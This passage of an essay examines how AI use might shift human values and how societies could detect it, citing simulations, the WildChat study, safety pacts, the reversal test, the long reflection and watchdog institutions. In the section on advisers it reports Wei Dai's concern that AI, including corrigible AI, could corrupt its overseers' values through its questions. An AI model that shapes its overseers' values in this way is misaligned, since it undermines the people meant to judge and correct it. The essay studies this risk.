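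The threshold seems easy to cross with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking, and anything an AI learns independently of people. It also deals with factual beliefs, where a group's conclusion can be compared with a correct answer. If people's values converged in the same way, the model could describe the loss of variety but could not show whether the values they settled on were worse.

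The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, which exchanged views on four contentious topics with an AI authority. The agents gradually converged near one extreme on each topic. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and people may be more stubborn.

### Looking for lock-in in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and picked out the 2.5 per cent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

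The main measure of variety depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that a typical pair shares a branch of about a thousand concepts.

The variety of value-related concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The evidence about updates was more consistent. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, updates were associated with less variety on all six of their measures, but only two of these associations were statistically significant.

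Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why variety dropped after the updates. A new version might, for example, be better at certain tasks and so attract more messages about them. A limitation that matters more for value drift is that the measure tracks the subjects people raise and not necessarily the positions they take. Messages arguing for and against abortion rights could contain much the same concepts, so if everyone came to agree about abortion but still talked about many subjects, the measure might not change.

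### Stable individuals in a distorted population

Researchers measuring people's positions could be misled if they looked only at how many individuals had changed. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) shows how, using a simulation of 1,238 AI agents given the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey. The agents each held about six conversations on subjects such as remote work and the retirement age, and kept summaries of them. The researchers ran the simulation with three language models.

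Another AI judged each agent's values after its first two conversations and again over its whole history. By the stricter of two criteria, between 1.9 and 6.4 per cent of agents' values drifted, depending on the model. Yet the population's mix of values was badly distorted. In the survey data, 10.3 per cent of agents were in a group with traditional values and a strong concern for economic and physical security. By the end, the judge placed between 18.4 and 39.2 per cent in that group. The share with moderate values on both dimensions fell from 19.8 per cent to between 6.6 and 13.0 per cent.

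Both results can be true because they are measured from different starting points. The population figures start from the values the researchers assigned, while the drift figures start from the values agents expressed in their first two conversations. More than half of the agents already failed to express their assigned values in those conversations, so most of the distortion probably came from agents that misrepresented their values from the start rather than from later changes.

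A study of people that began in 2026 could have the same problem, because its baseline would already include any effect of the first few years of chatbot use.

Even a rate of drift that really is low can transform a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of a population hold an unusual value, and 4 per cent of the population change their values. If everyone who changes belongs to the unusual group, that group loses four-fifths of its members, although the values of 96 per cent of the population stay the same. Researchers therefore need to report how many people changed, who they were and in which direction they changed.

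The simulation is not evidence about how quickly AI changes human values. Atif and colleagues do not claim that their agents' conversations reproduce how people's values change over time, though the low rates of drift resemble the stability that long-term studies have found in people. Judging values from conversation is also difficult. Agreement between the AI judge and human annotators was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

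### A study that could separate opinions from values

An experiment based on the forest example could distinguish a change in values from a change in opinion. Researchers would first record what participants believe about several proposed developments, whether they support each one, and how they rank nature against jobs and other goods. They would then randomly assign participants either to talk with an AI that argues for clearing the forest or to have an equally long conversation about something else. Afterwards they would tell everyone the facts about the forest and ask about all the developments again.

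| Result | What has probably changed |
|---|---|
| People stop supporting the clearance when they learn that the forest is not scrubland | A factual belief |
| They still support it, but their views on other places are the same as before | An opinion about one project |
| They still support it, and also put jobs above nature in cases the AI never mentioned | The weight they give to nature |

The last result would be more convincing if people also made choices with real consequences, such as giving less of their own money to conservation. The change would need to last many months, given how much the effects on policy opinions faded.

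Parts of this design already exist. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people had either a reflective conversation with an AI or an unrelated one of the same length. The researchers measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, before the conversation, straight afterwards and 14 days later. This trait affects how people think about many subjects, so a change in it would be deeper than a new opinion. A study of values could use the same method with a longer follow-up.

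It would also need many more people, about 6,300 in each of two groups, to reliably detect a shift of one-twentieth of a standard deviation. A shift that size would be small for one person but could matter across a society. If half the participants dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 25,000.

Trying to change the values of that many people would be hard to justify. A more acceptable experiment would compare two ordinary styles of assistant over a year. One would answer moral questions with its own verdict, and the other would first ask users what mattered to them. AI companies could run this experiment most easily, but Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers.

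Assigning individuals at random would still miss changes that spread from person to person. If assistants altered what everyone read and talked about, both groups would change together and researchers would find no difference between them. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole schools or towns, or by introducing a new assistant in some places a year before others.

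## Checks that ask whether people would endorse the change

An indicator can show that people's values or ways of living have changed, and an experiment may show why, but somebody still has to judge whether people would endorse the change on informed reflection. Nobody can observe ideal reflection, so philosophers have proposed cruder checks that ordinary people could carry out. The same problem is the practical obstacle to coherent extrapolated volition. The cruder checks can fail if the judges' own values have drifted along with everyone else's, or if the judges hold to earlier values without knowing what people have gained since.

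### Safety pacts

Bostrom suggested safety pacts to guard against unexpected drift in people's basic preferences when they install or learn new mental capacities. Under such a pact, trusted agents can undo an alteration to a person's mind. In a second version, an upload copies itself and appoints the copy to oversee the alteration, and the copy can reverse it within some interval if it judges the change to be for the worse.

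Trusted agents have to guess what the earlier self would have thought, whereas the copy can look at the result and give its own opinion. But this works only while the copy stays as it was. A copy that spends ten years watching its altered twin will also learn things that may change its values.

The length of the interval matters most when the change is slow. Suppose an upload's interest in its friends falls by 5 per cent a year after the alteration. A copy that has to decide within a year will see that 95 per cent of the original interest remains and may let the alteration stand. After ten years only 60 per cent would remain, but the copy could no longer reverse the alteration. With a longer interval the copy would catch the loss, but until the interval ended the altered upload could not count on keeping any part of its new life.

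A society can sometimes arrange for one part of itself to change later than the rest and use that part as the overseer, since it cannot copy itself before it changes.

### A town that lets children have AI companions

In an imagined example, a town lets a company offer AI companions to its children. The companions play games, remember what children tell them and are always available to talk. A neighbouring town agrees to wait five years, and the two towns make a pact.

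| Question | What the towns agree |
|---|---|
| What do people want to protect? | Before the launch, parents, teachers and children in both towns write down what they would count as a loss, such as children choosing a companion over a friend who is free to play |
| Who judges? | A group of 12 from each town, including teenagers, much like two small citizens' panels. Each group reaches its own view before hearing the other's |
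| When? | After two years and again after five |
| With what information? | Time-use records and interviews from both towns, and the results of a trial in which a random selection of families switch their companions off for a month |
| With what power to reverse? | The company's licence ends after five years unless both groups vote to renew it. If only one does, children who have companions keep them for another year, but no new children start |

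Suppose children's time playing with one another falls from 14 to 9 hours a week in the first town and stays at 14 in the second. The second town's group is appalled. The first town's group is not worried, because children quarrel less and the shy ones have someone to talk to. The first group may have adapted to the loss, and the second has never seen what the companions do well.

Each town's judges could then try the other town's experience for a month. Judges from the second town would spend time with families that have companions, and judges from the first would go without them. If the visitors object less after meeting a shy child who has begun to talk, some of their objection probably came from ignorance. If parents in the first town see their children knocking on neighbours' doors again and want it to continue, they were probably content before because they had adapted to the companions.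 This evidence would be far from conclusive, since visitors might come to like an engaging companion within a month whether or not it was good for children.

A town also has less power to reverse a change than an upload does. A child who got a companion at six is 11 when the licence ends. Withdrawing the companion cannot give back five years of play, and the child may miss the companion badly. The pact mainly protects children who do not have one yet.

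The second town may change too, because its children will come across companions at their cousins' houses. If 15 per cent of the remaining families get one each year despite the agreement, only 44 per cent will still be without one after five years, and 20 per cent after ten. The families that hold out will be unusual, so their views will be a poor guide to what the town used to think. The written statements from before the launch will not change, but they will cover only the questions people thought to ask at the time.

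### Attachment to the way things are

People asked to judge a change may defend earlier values simply because they dislike change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

One of the studies they cite asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had the more reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

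The reversal test applies when people think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad. They then consider whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they think so, they need to explain why the present amount is better than either a little more or a little less. Most quantities can take many values, only a few of which are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

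In the example of the two towns, the judges from the second town think it is bad for children to play together for 9 hours a week instead of 14. Someone could ask them whether 19 hours would be bad too. If they say 19 would be better still, they pass the test, because they want more play and are not just defending what they are used to. If they think 19 would be too many, they need a reason, for example that the extra hours would cut into sleep.

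Bostrom and Ord consider four general reasons for keeping things as they are:

- **Adaptation.** Evolution may already have tuned a trait to its best value, as it probably has for the size of the human heart relative to the body. A traditionalist could say the same of customs that have survived centuries of competition. But conditions change, and what helps people to reproduce does not always make their lives go well.
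- **Transition costs.** A change may be worthwhile in itself but too expensive to make, as switching to metric units might be for the United States.
- **Risk.** The possible losses may be larger than the possible gains.
- **Existing people.** Some philosophers think that we have no duty to replace ourselves with different people who would have better lives.

A more elaborate version, the double reversal test, takes all these reasons into account at once. Suppose a school closes and children have to travel further to see one another. The town opens a youth club, which keeps their time together at 14 hours. Years later the school reopens, and if the club stays open the children will have 17 hours together. If the town would not close the club to return to 14, it apparently thinks 17 is better, even after allowing for costs and risks. It therefore had a strong reason to open the club even before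 the school closed.

The test has limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. It needs a quantity that can go up or down gradually, such as hours of play, so it does not easily apply to a yes-or-no choice such as whether to have slavery. Its result is also less clear for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. It concerns only consequences, so it cannot settle whether a change would violate somebody's rights.

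The test's most important limit for detecting drift is that a judge with thoroughly corrupted values can pass it. Bob, the man whose AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist, now wants more exposure to conspiracy theories and would object to having less. He passes because he has no bias towards the status quo. The test can correct that bias in a judge's reasoning, but it cannot show whose values should decide.

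The test can at least be applied to both sides. After five years, the companions are the status quo in the first town. If its judges object equally to an extra hour of companion time and to an hour less, they too have to explain why the current amount is best.

### What the earlier self could not have known

Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen or valued literature, music or poetry. If it had made a safety pact, the pact's overseers might have seen a modern human reading all day and concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

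The same difficulty arises within a single life. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as they mature, and that nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. But an unaltered copy of a seven-year-old might be dismayed that the teenager that child became would rather kiss people than play with toys. If the copy had the power to reverse changes it disliked, it could prevent adolescence.

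Telling the overseer more about the new way of life would help, but it may be unable to appreciate some gains until it acquires new tastes or abilities, and by then it is no longer the earlier self. It is therefore useful to record how the overseer's opinion changes as well as its final verdict. This would help distinguish an overseer that corrected a factual mistake, for example by learning that teenagers still have friends, from one that changed its mind only after going through puberty, which made it a different and perhaps better judge.

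### Wrongs that a society does not see

An overseer loyal to the past may also protect serious wrongs. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our own society is probably committing at least one. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

The first argument is inductive. Nearly every society has had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

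His second argument is that there are many ways to be badly wrong. We might be mistaken about animals, abortion, prisons, global poverty or our duties to future people. If we are 95 per cent confident that we have avoided catastrophe on each of 15 independent questions, the chance that we have avoided it on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent.

The 46 per cent figure depends on how the possible errors are related. Williams thinks it is too high, partly because some errors exclude each other. For example, a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of having made none would be 1 − 15 × 0.05, or 25 per cent. But errors might also go together, because people who reason well about one moral question may reason well about others. If a society makes either all 15 errors or none, the chance of having made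 none is 95 per cent. So if moral mistakes tend to cluster, the second argument is weaker than 46 per cent would imply. The first argument still gives a reason to doubt that we should be 95 per cent confident about each question.

Williams writes for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. A weaker version of his conclusion does not need this assumption, because people can be wrong about what they would endorse on informed reflection. A society might therefore be doing something terrible by its own members' considered standards.

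Williams does not think we can respond by guarding against each possible error separately, because precautions against one often make another more likely. For example, a country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or it may be fighting too few to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster intellectual progress, in science as well as ethics, so that people find their mistakes sooner. To stop harming dolphins, people might need to learn that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and how to catch fish without those nets. Those facts would also have to reach the people who make the rules. Williams thinks such progress could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including austerity and some loss of privacy, though he accepts that later generations might need to reverse these measures too.

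He also wants societies to stay able to change course, by saving money and avoiding laws that are hard to repeal. His example of what not to do is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If enough states had ratified it, it could have protected slaveholders' values indefinitely, by denying the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocking any later amendment on the subject.

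Williams suggests sunset clauses, which end a policy automatically unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. They know what the policy has achieved, so they are less likely to reject it out of ignorance, but it may also have caused their values to drift. A safety pact instead gives power to people who have not changed, though they may not understand the policy's benefits.

The two towns tried to get both advantages by requiring both groups to vote for renewal, but that rule favours the old way of life whenever the groups disagree. If a state had abolished slavery for five years on the same terms, with a neighbouring slave state as the overseer, the neighbour would have voted against renewal and slavery could have returned. Such a pact is therefore suitable only where going back would not put anyone under the power of others. That condition is itself a moral judgement, and slaveholders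 would have rejected it.

### The long reflection

A civilisation may face choices that it cannot try out first because nobody could undo them, such as how to settle other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity should go through a "long reflection" before making them. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill describes this as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, by Stocker, cites a description from the Global Priorities Institute in which people might also have improved cognitive abilities to help them.

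A ten-thousand-year reflection would give people far more time than any safety pact to learn what they stand to gain or lose. But it would do little to stop the values of the people judging from drifting. It would span about 400 generations, and those who finished it might share few values with those who began it. Supporters could reply that people should endorse changes of mind that come from free and informed debate. That is true, but somebody would have to check that the debate stayed free and informed.

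Hanson (2021) attacked the idea of a long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He quoted proposals for it to last from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. He argued that people would get used to a static world of discussion and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the reflection might go on for ever.

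This risk depends heavily on how long the reflection lasts. Suppose the arrangement has a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent in each century. The total risk is then about 3 per cent over three centuries, 63 per cent over ten thousand years, and nearly 100 per cent over a million years.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the disagreement is about values, because Hanson does not particularly want the future to be good by present human standards. Even if this is true of Hanson, it does not answer his point about vetoes, because people who do want to preserve human values have at least as much reason as he does to fear a society stuck in permanent debate.

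*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Williams's argument supports this concern, because he thinks many moral discoveries depend on scientific ones. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection. To become safe enough to reflect, humanity may first have to make the sort of irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to settle, such as creating a world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe.

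MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of what he calls "viatopia", a state from which humanity could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future would be. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. *Why Viatopia is Important* describes one route he has proposed, a global constitutional convention that people repeatedly extend as they discover more that they need to consider.

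This version partly answers Hanson's objection. If the convention ends unless people agree to extend it, a small group cannot keep it going by veto, although a contented majority could still extend it. Hanson allowed that people might manage to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. What the two towns did is also closer to that than to ten thousand years of debate.

### Advisers that change the people they advise

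People who carry out any of these checks will probably ask AI systems for help. In the discussion of his essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2019) warned that AI could corrupt people's values even when nobody intends it to. He included corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its overseers. Such a system may need to ask them about many things it is unsure of, and Dai pointed out that these questions could themselves corrupt the overseers.

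Suppose an AI tries to learn what a judge in the first town values by asking her to compare thousands of pairs of imaginary childhoods. To get through them, she starts judging each childhood by its hours of play and number of friends. By the end, she may always think about childhood this way. The AI would then have accurately learned the values she holds now, but not the ones she started with.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic. He argued that overseers who care about philosophical questions will worry about value drift and tell the AI so. If they are cautious enough, a corrigible AI would try not to corrupt them. Dai replied that people may want to be cautious without knowing how. Competition would also push companies to build AI that obeys its users, many of whom may not be cautious. Giving overseers the power instead could corrupt them in another way.

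Shah also argued that the problem does not depend on AI, because a question that would corrupt an overseer could do so even if she thought of it herself. This is right, but an AI could ask her far more such questions than she would think of herself. Shah suggested that the AI could help develop a theory of value corruption and hold back any risky questions until the theory was ready.

Developing that theory would require good philosophy, and Dai doubted that AI would be as good at philosophy as at technology, partly because there may be more demand for technical skill. Shah thought philosophy might be easier to automate than Dai expected, since AI has so much philosophical writing to learn from, but he admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism.

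Shah saw the deliberate corruption of people's values by companies or governments as a problem of incentives that policy might solve. Dai also wanted technical defences, such as an AI that can distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and an AI that refers to idealised versions of people so that it could repair damage to the real ones. He wanted work on the second design to start early because he expected that any corruption before an AI switched to it would probably never be undone. Both defences would require progress on understanding what counts as good reasoning, and the second would also require choosing which idealisation to use.

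A simpler precaution is to ask AI only to set out the arguments on every side and leave the verdict to people. This would help, but the AI would still have a great deal of influence. If every argument has four serious replies, six rounds of reply produce 4,096 (4⁶) lines of debate. Nobody could read them all, so the AI would have to choose which ones people saw.

The two towns could measure that influence by giving AI advisers to half the judges, chosen at random, and letting the others deliberate without them. If the halves reached different verdicts, the towns would know that the advice had made a difference, but not whether it had informed the judges or misled them. Agreement would be reassuring only if the judges without advisers had not already formed their values through years of talking to similar AI systems. Shah noted the same difficulty with judging the past. It seems to him that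 philosophical progress has improved the world over the last few centuries, but if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we would not see it as corruption.

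## Institutions that could watch for drift

The two towns and their pact are imaginary, but governments and religious communities have set up bodies that do parts of the same work. Although nobody designed these bodies to detect value drift, they show what tends to happen when somebody has the job of warning a society about where it is heading.

### Experts who advised Congress

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) reports that OTA produced about 750 studies and other papers. OTA could require any federal department to supply information. Its board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, could summon witnesses. But OTA could begin a study only if a committee chair or the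 board requested it, or if its director consulted the board first. It set out options for Congress without recommending any.

In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. The review was an important part of the debate, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had also been campaigning for a ban.

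Critics often complained that OTA was slow, because some of its reports took 18 months or more and Congress might already have voted by then. Such delays matter less for value drift, which can take decades. A report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars made a more relevant criticism, that OTA could overlook the combined social effects of technologies that seemed unrelated. Separate studies of cars, television and air conditioning might each have found that neighbours would talk on the porch slightly less often, but nobody would have had the job of adding these losses together.

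OTA also struggled to stay out of party politics. In the 1980s it doubted that President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the project. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the disputed study, and they praised it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. A public body that announced a decline in friendship or faith could expect more trouble than OTA faced over a question about engineering.

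Congress closed OTA in 1995, mainly on the grounds that it duplicated the work of other agencies. The closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs (Los Angeles Times, *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP*, 1995). The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to do so, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has had its own technology assessment office since 2019. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would give that office a permanent basis in law.

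### Danish citizens' panels

Experts can estimate what a technology will do, but they have no special authority on whether people should want it. In the 1980s Denmark began putting that question to ordinary citizens at consensus conferences. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) describes panels of 12 to 16 people who prepare over two weekends and then question witnesses in public. Each panel writes a joint report for politicians and the public, and does not decide its conclusions by majority vote.

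The Danish Parliament declined to fund work on animals in a research programme after a 1987 conference on gene technology. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it decided against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy. Members of Parliament may already have been leaning towards both decisions, so the conferences may not have caused them. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of Parliament and concluded that such participation should assist ordinary decision-making, not replace it.

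A small panel can easily miss a minority. If 5 per cent of the population hold a value that a technology threatens, the chance that a random panel of 14 includes none of them is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent. Panels also depend on what witnesses tell them. At a 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts assured the panel that nobody could patent medical treatments, a claim the panel members could hardly check with only two weekends to prepare.

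Politicians may also ignore the concerns that matter most to the public. *Listened to, but not heard!* (2018) found that parliamentary debates on genetically modified food left out a central public objection, that such food seemed unnatural. This objection would be particularly easy to overlook in a technical assessment, because people may still hold it even if the food is safe.

The Danish Board of Technology, which organised the conferences, lost its state funding and became a non-profit foundation in 2012. It still aims its work at Parliament, other public bodies, experts and companies, but it now has to find sponsors for its projects.

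### The Welsh Commissioner

A permanent official can return to the same question year after year, unlike a citizens' panel, which disbands after it reports. Wales created such an official, the Future Generations Commissioner, under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. The Act also sets seven goals for the country, including cohesive communities and a thriving Welsh language.

These goals are a written reference standard, and the Welsh Government reports every October on indicators of progress towards them. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), the 2025 report found that volunteering had risen while healthy life expectancy, community cohesion and participation had fallen. Wales therefore has something close to a working detector, although few people consult it. The current Commissioner, Derek Walker, has complained that the indicators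 "are not very visible", and public bodies do not have to use them to monitor their own work.

Walker is right to oppose revising the indicators continually, because "we'll just keep moving the goalposts". But by 2050 the goals that people helped write in the 2010s will be an old V0, and some people in Wales may have good reasons to reject parts of it. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), recommended another national conversation about the country's future by the end of 2029. If Wales adopted new goals then but kept reporting on the old ones too, people could see where the two sets led to different conclusions.

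The Commissioner's strongest power is to review how a public body takes account of the long term. The body must supply information, and it must take reasonable steps to follow his recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses an alternative. Commissioners used this power only twice in ten years. Sophie Howe, who held the post before Walker, said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough.

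The best-known decision on an issue Howe took up was about a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. In *Commissioner challenges £1bn M4 road*, a statement by her office, she objected that the plan ignored trends such as rising rail travel and driverless cars. The planning inspector found a "compelling case" for the road, but in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to build it because of its cost and the permanent damage it would do to nearby wetlands. According to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), he would have refused on environmental grounds even if Wales could have afforded it.

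Howe welcomed the decision, but there is no direct evidence that she changed it. Soon afterwards she arranged a meeting with the Welsh Government to discuss fundamental differences between their interpretations of the Act, as Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*. Drakeford and the inspector agreed that the road would harm the wetlands, but disagreed about how much that harm mattered and whether anyone could repair it.

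The Senedd (Welsh Parliament) committee judged the Act's overall progress to be mixed, with good practice in some places but little change across the whole system. The nearly 350 people who took part in its public engagement generally knew little about the Act. One economist told the committee that the Commissioner had about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

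### Hungary and Finland

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as the country's first guardian of future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and try to halt activities that damaged the environment. Since 2012 the guardian has been a deputy in the general human rights ombudsman's office, with less independent power.

The deputy can still contribute to important decisions. In 2018 the Hungarian president asked the Constitutional Court to examine a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy had argued for stricter protection of groundwater, and the court struck the bill down. Much of the English-language writing about the office comes from people who have held it or campaign for similar bodies, so it is hard to judge how often the deputy succeeds.

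Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which began as a temporary committee in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. The government sends parliament a report on the future once in each electoral term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It does not normally handle bills, so its members can consider distant problems without having to negotiate over an upcoming vote. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found in 2020 that the committee had become an established part of Finnish long-term planning but had limited direct influence on legislation.

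The committee's members also sit on other committees and can bring its ideas to them. The members probably already believe parliament should keep the committee, which helps explain why it has outlasted OTA.

### How the Amish review technology

The bodies described so far mostly look for effects on health, the environment or the economy. Amish congregations ask directly whether a technology is weakening their community life. Each congregation, or district, has about 20 to 40 families and its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules. Members review these rules twice a year before communion, and they hold communion only once they broadly agree.

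Somebody often starts using a new device before the district has a rule about it. Ministers and neighbours watch how it affects family and community life, and the district then permits, limits or refuses it. The best-documented example is their treatment of the telephone in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Some families installed telephones at home in the early 1900s, and church leaders forbade this around 1910 because they were concerned about gossip and ties to the outside world. Families later asked for a way to call a doctor in an emergency, so districts began to allow shared telephones in small sheds away from the house, where farmers could call the vet without having a telephone at home that might interrupt dinner.

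The communication scholar Diane Zimmerman Umble studied the dispute in *Holding the Line* (1996). The ban came during a split in the church, so it was partly about authority and group loyalty. It was still a more precise response than accepting or rejecting the telephone outright, because it kept some of the benefits while protecting meals and visits.

This method suits a district where people see one another every day and largely agree on what they want to protect. It has serious drawbacks for those who disagree. Only men can be ministers, and baptised members who break the rules risk being shunned. The abolition objection applies here too, because a rule that protects the community's values also protects any injustice within them.

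Districts now have to decide about electric bicycles, which some allow, and smartphones, which are much harder to supervise than cars because people can hide them in a pocket.

### Keeping communities that live differently

Communities that make different choices about a technology can serve as comparison groups for one another. A civilisation has no such groups if it adopts the technology everywhere at once.

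Researchers have used religious communities in this way to study asthma. The Amish and the Hutterites have similar European ancestry and ways of life, but the Amish run traditional dairy farms while the Hutterites use large, industrialised ones. In 2016 Michelle Stein and colleagues reported that about 5 per cent of Amish schoolchildren had asthma, compared with 21 per cent of Hutterite schoolchildren. The researchers also gave mice extracts of dust from homes in both communities, and only the Amish dust protected them. The comparison suggested that the difference in farming was a cause, and the experiment made this more credible. A similar comparison for values would be harder to confirm, because researchers couldn't use mice to test effects on friendship.

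A technology's effects are much easier to detect with several comparison communities than with one. Suppose the hours that people spend visiting one another vary between communities for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 hours a week. If one community adopts a technology and one refuses it, the difference between them has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 hours, so a real loss of 2 hours would not stand out. With 20 communities on each side, the standard error falls to 0.6 hours and the same loss would stand out clearly. The merging of thousands of peasant cultures into a few, which Hanson complains about, has therefore also removed evidence, whether or not he is right to forecast that insular groups will come to dominate.

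Three things weaken such comparisons:

- **Self-selection.** Roughly 15 per cent of Amish children do not join the church as adults. Their absence can distort an average, as dropouts do in a long survey. If satisfaction averages 7 out of 10 overall and 5 among those who leave, it averages about 7.35 among those who stay.
- **Migration.** People who leave take habits and friendships with them, and those who visit or return bring new ones back. If people move towards whichever community suits them, both communities may look content even though neither way of life would suit everybody.
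- **Trade.** The Amish sell furniture to outsiders, use modern hospitals and hire drivers. Their lives do not show what would happen if everyone lived as they do. Trade can also spread a technology's effects to people who refuse it. If a technology costs its users 5 hours of company a week, and 40 per cent of that effect reaches the comparison group, researchers will measure a loss of only 3 hours.

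Amish districts are probably better compared with one another than with the rest of America. There are well over 2,000 of them, they share most of their beliefs, and they make separate decisions about devices such as electric bicycles. Before any district decides on a device, researchers could record how often people in many districts visit one another. But the districts that allow the device may already be less strict in other ways, and many Amish people would not welcome the researchers.

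A state that wants such comparisons should protect communities that already choose to live differently, but not force anyone to stay in them. Letting people leave makes the comparisons less exact, but trapping children in a community to get better data would seriously wrong them.

### Four choices in designing a watchdog

The bodies differ most in who controls them and in what their warnings oblige anyone to do.

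| Body | Who controls it | Fixed review date | Who has to respond | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | A board of legislators from both parties | None | Nobody | None |
| Danish consensus conferences | First a state-funded board, now a foundation | None | Nobody | None |
| Welsh Commissioner | Ministers appoint and fund the Commissioner | A major report before each election | Public bodies that receive recommendations | None |
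| Finnish committee | Members of parliament | Once in each electoral term | Parliament replies to the government's report | None |
| Amish district | Its own members | Twice a year | The members | Can refuse a technology outright |

**Independence.** The Welsh Commissioner criticises the ministers who fund his office. A change in accounting rules now prevents him from saving money for expensive reviews. The Senedd committee called this unacceptable and wants the Welsh Government to consider letting parliament appoint and fund the Commissioner. That would not fully protect the office, since a parliament can close a body that serves it, as the US Congress did with OTA. Fixing a watchdog's budget for ten years and having several bodies share the appointments would make it harder for any one majority to silence it.

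**A fixed review date.** Regular reviews on fixed dates stop people from forgetting the question, but each review needs to measure change from the same starting point, or the baseline will shift. A district that reviews its way of life twice a year and accepts any loss of less than 2 per cent since the last review could in ten years lose about a third of what it wanted to protect without breaking its rule.

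**A duty to respond.** By July 2026, 50 public bodies had responded to the Welsh Commissioner's latest recommendations, and he counted 22 per cent of these as adopted and another 30 per cent as accepted. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned, though, of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the language of the Act while carrying on as before. A response can also become outdated when the government changes. Hutt (2026), the minister responsible, replied for the Welsh Government in March, but an election followed in May, so the Commissioner is asking the new government to reply again by 1 November. A stricter duty would require each response to name the action, the person responsible and the date by which others can check it.

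**The power to delay.** In 2001, Israel created a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation. The post lasted one term, and two academics told the Senedd committee that its considerable powers led to its abolition. A weaker power might survive longer, such as a watchdog's right to postpone two licences a year for six months each, provided it published its evidence. A short limit is sensible because some alarms will be false. In the earlier example, nine of the monitor's eighteen alarms were false, and six-month delays in those cases would be annoying, but permanent bans could do great harm. Delay would not remove the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can control a technology most easily before they know its effects.

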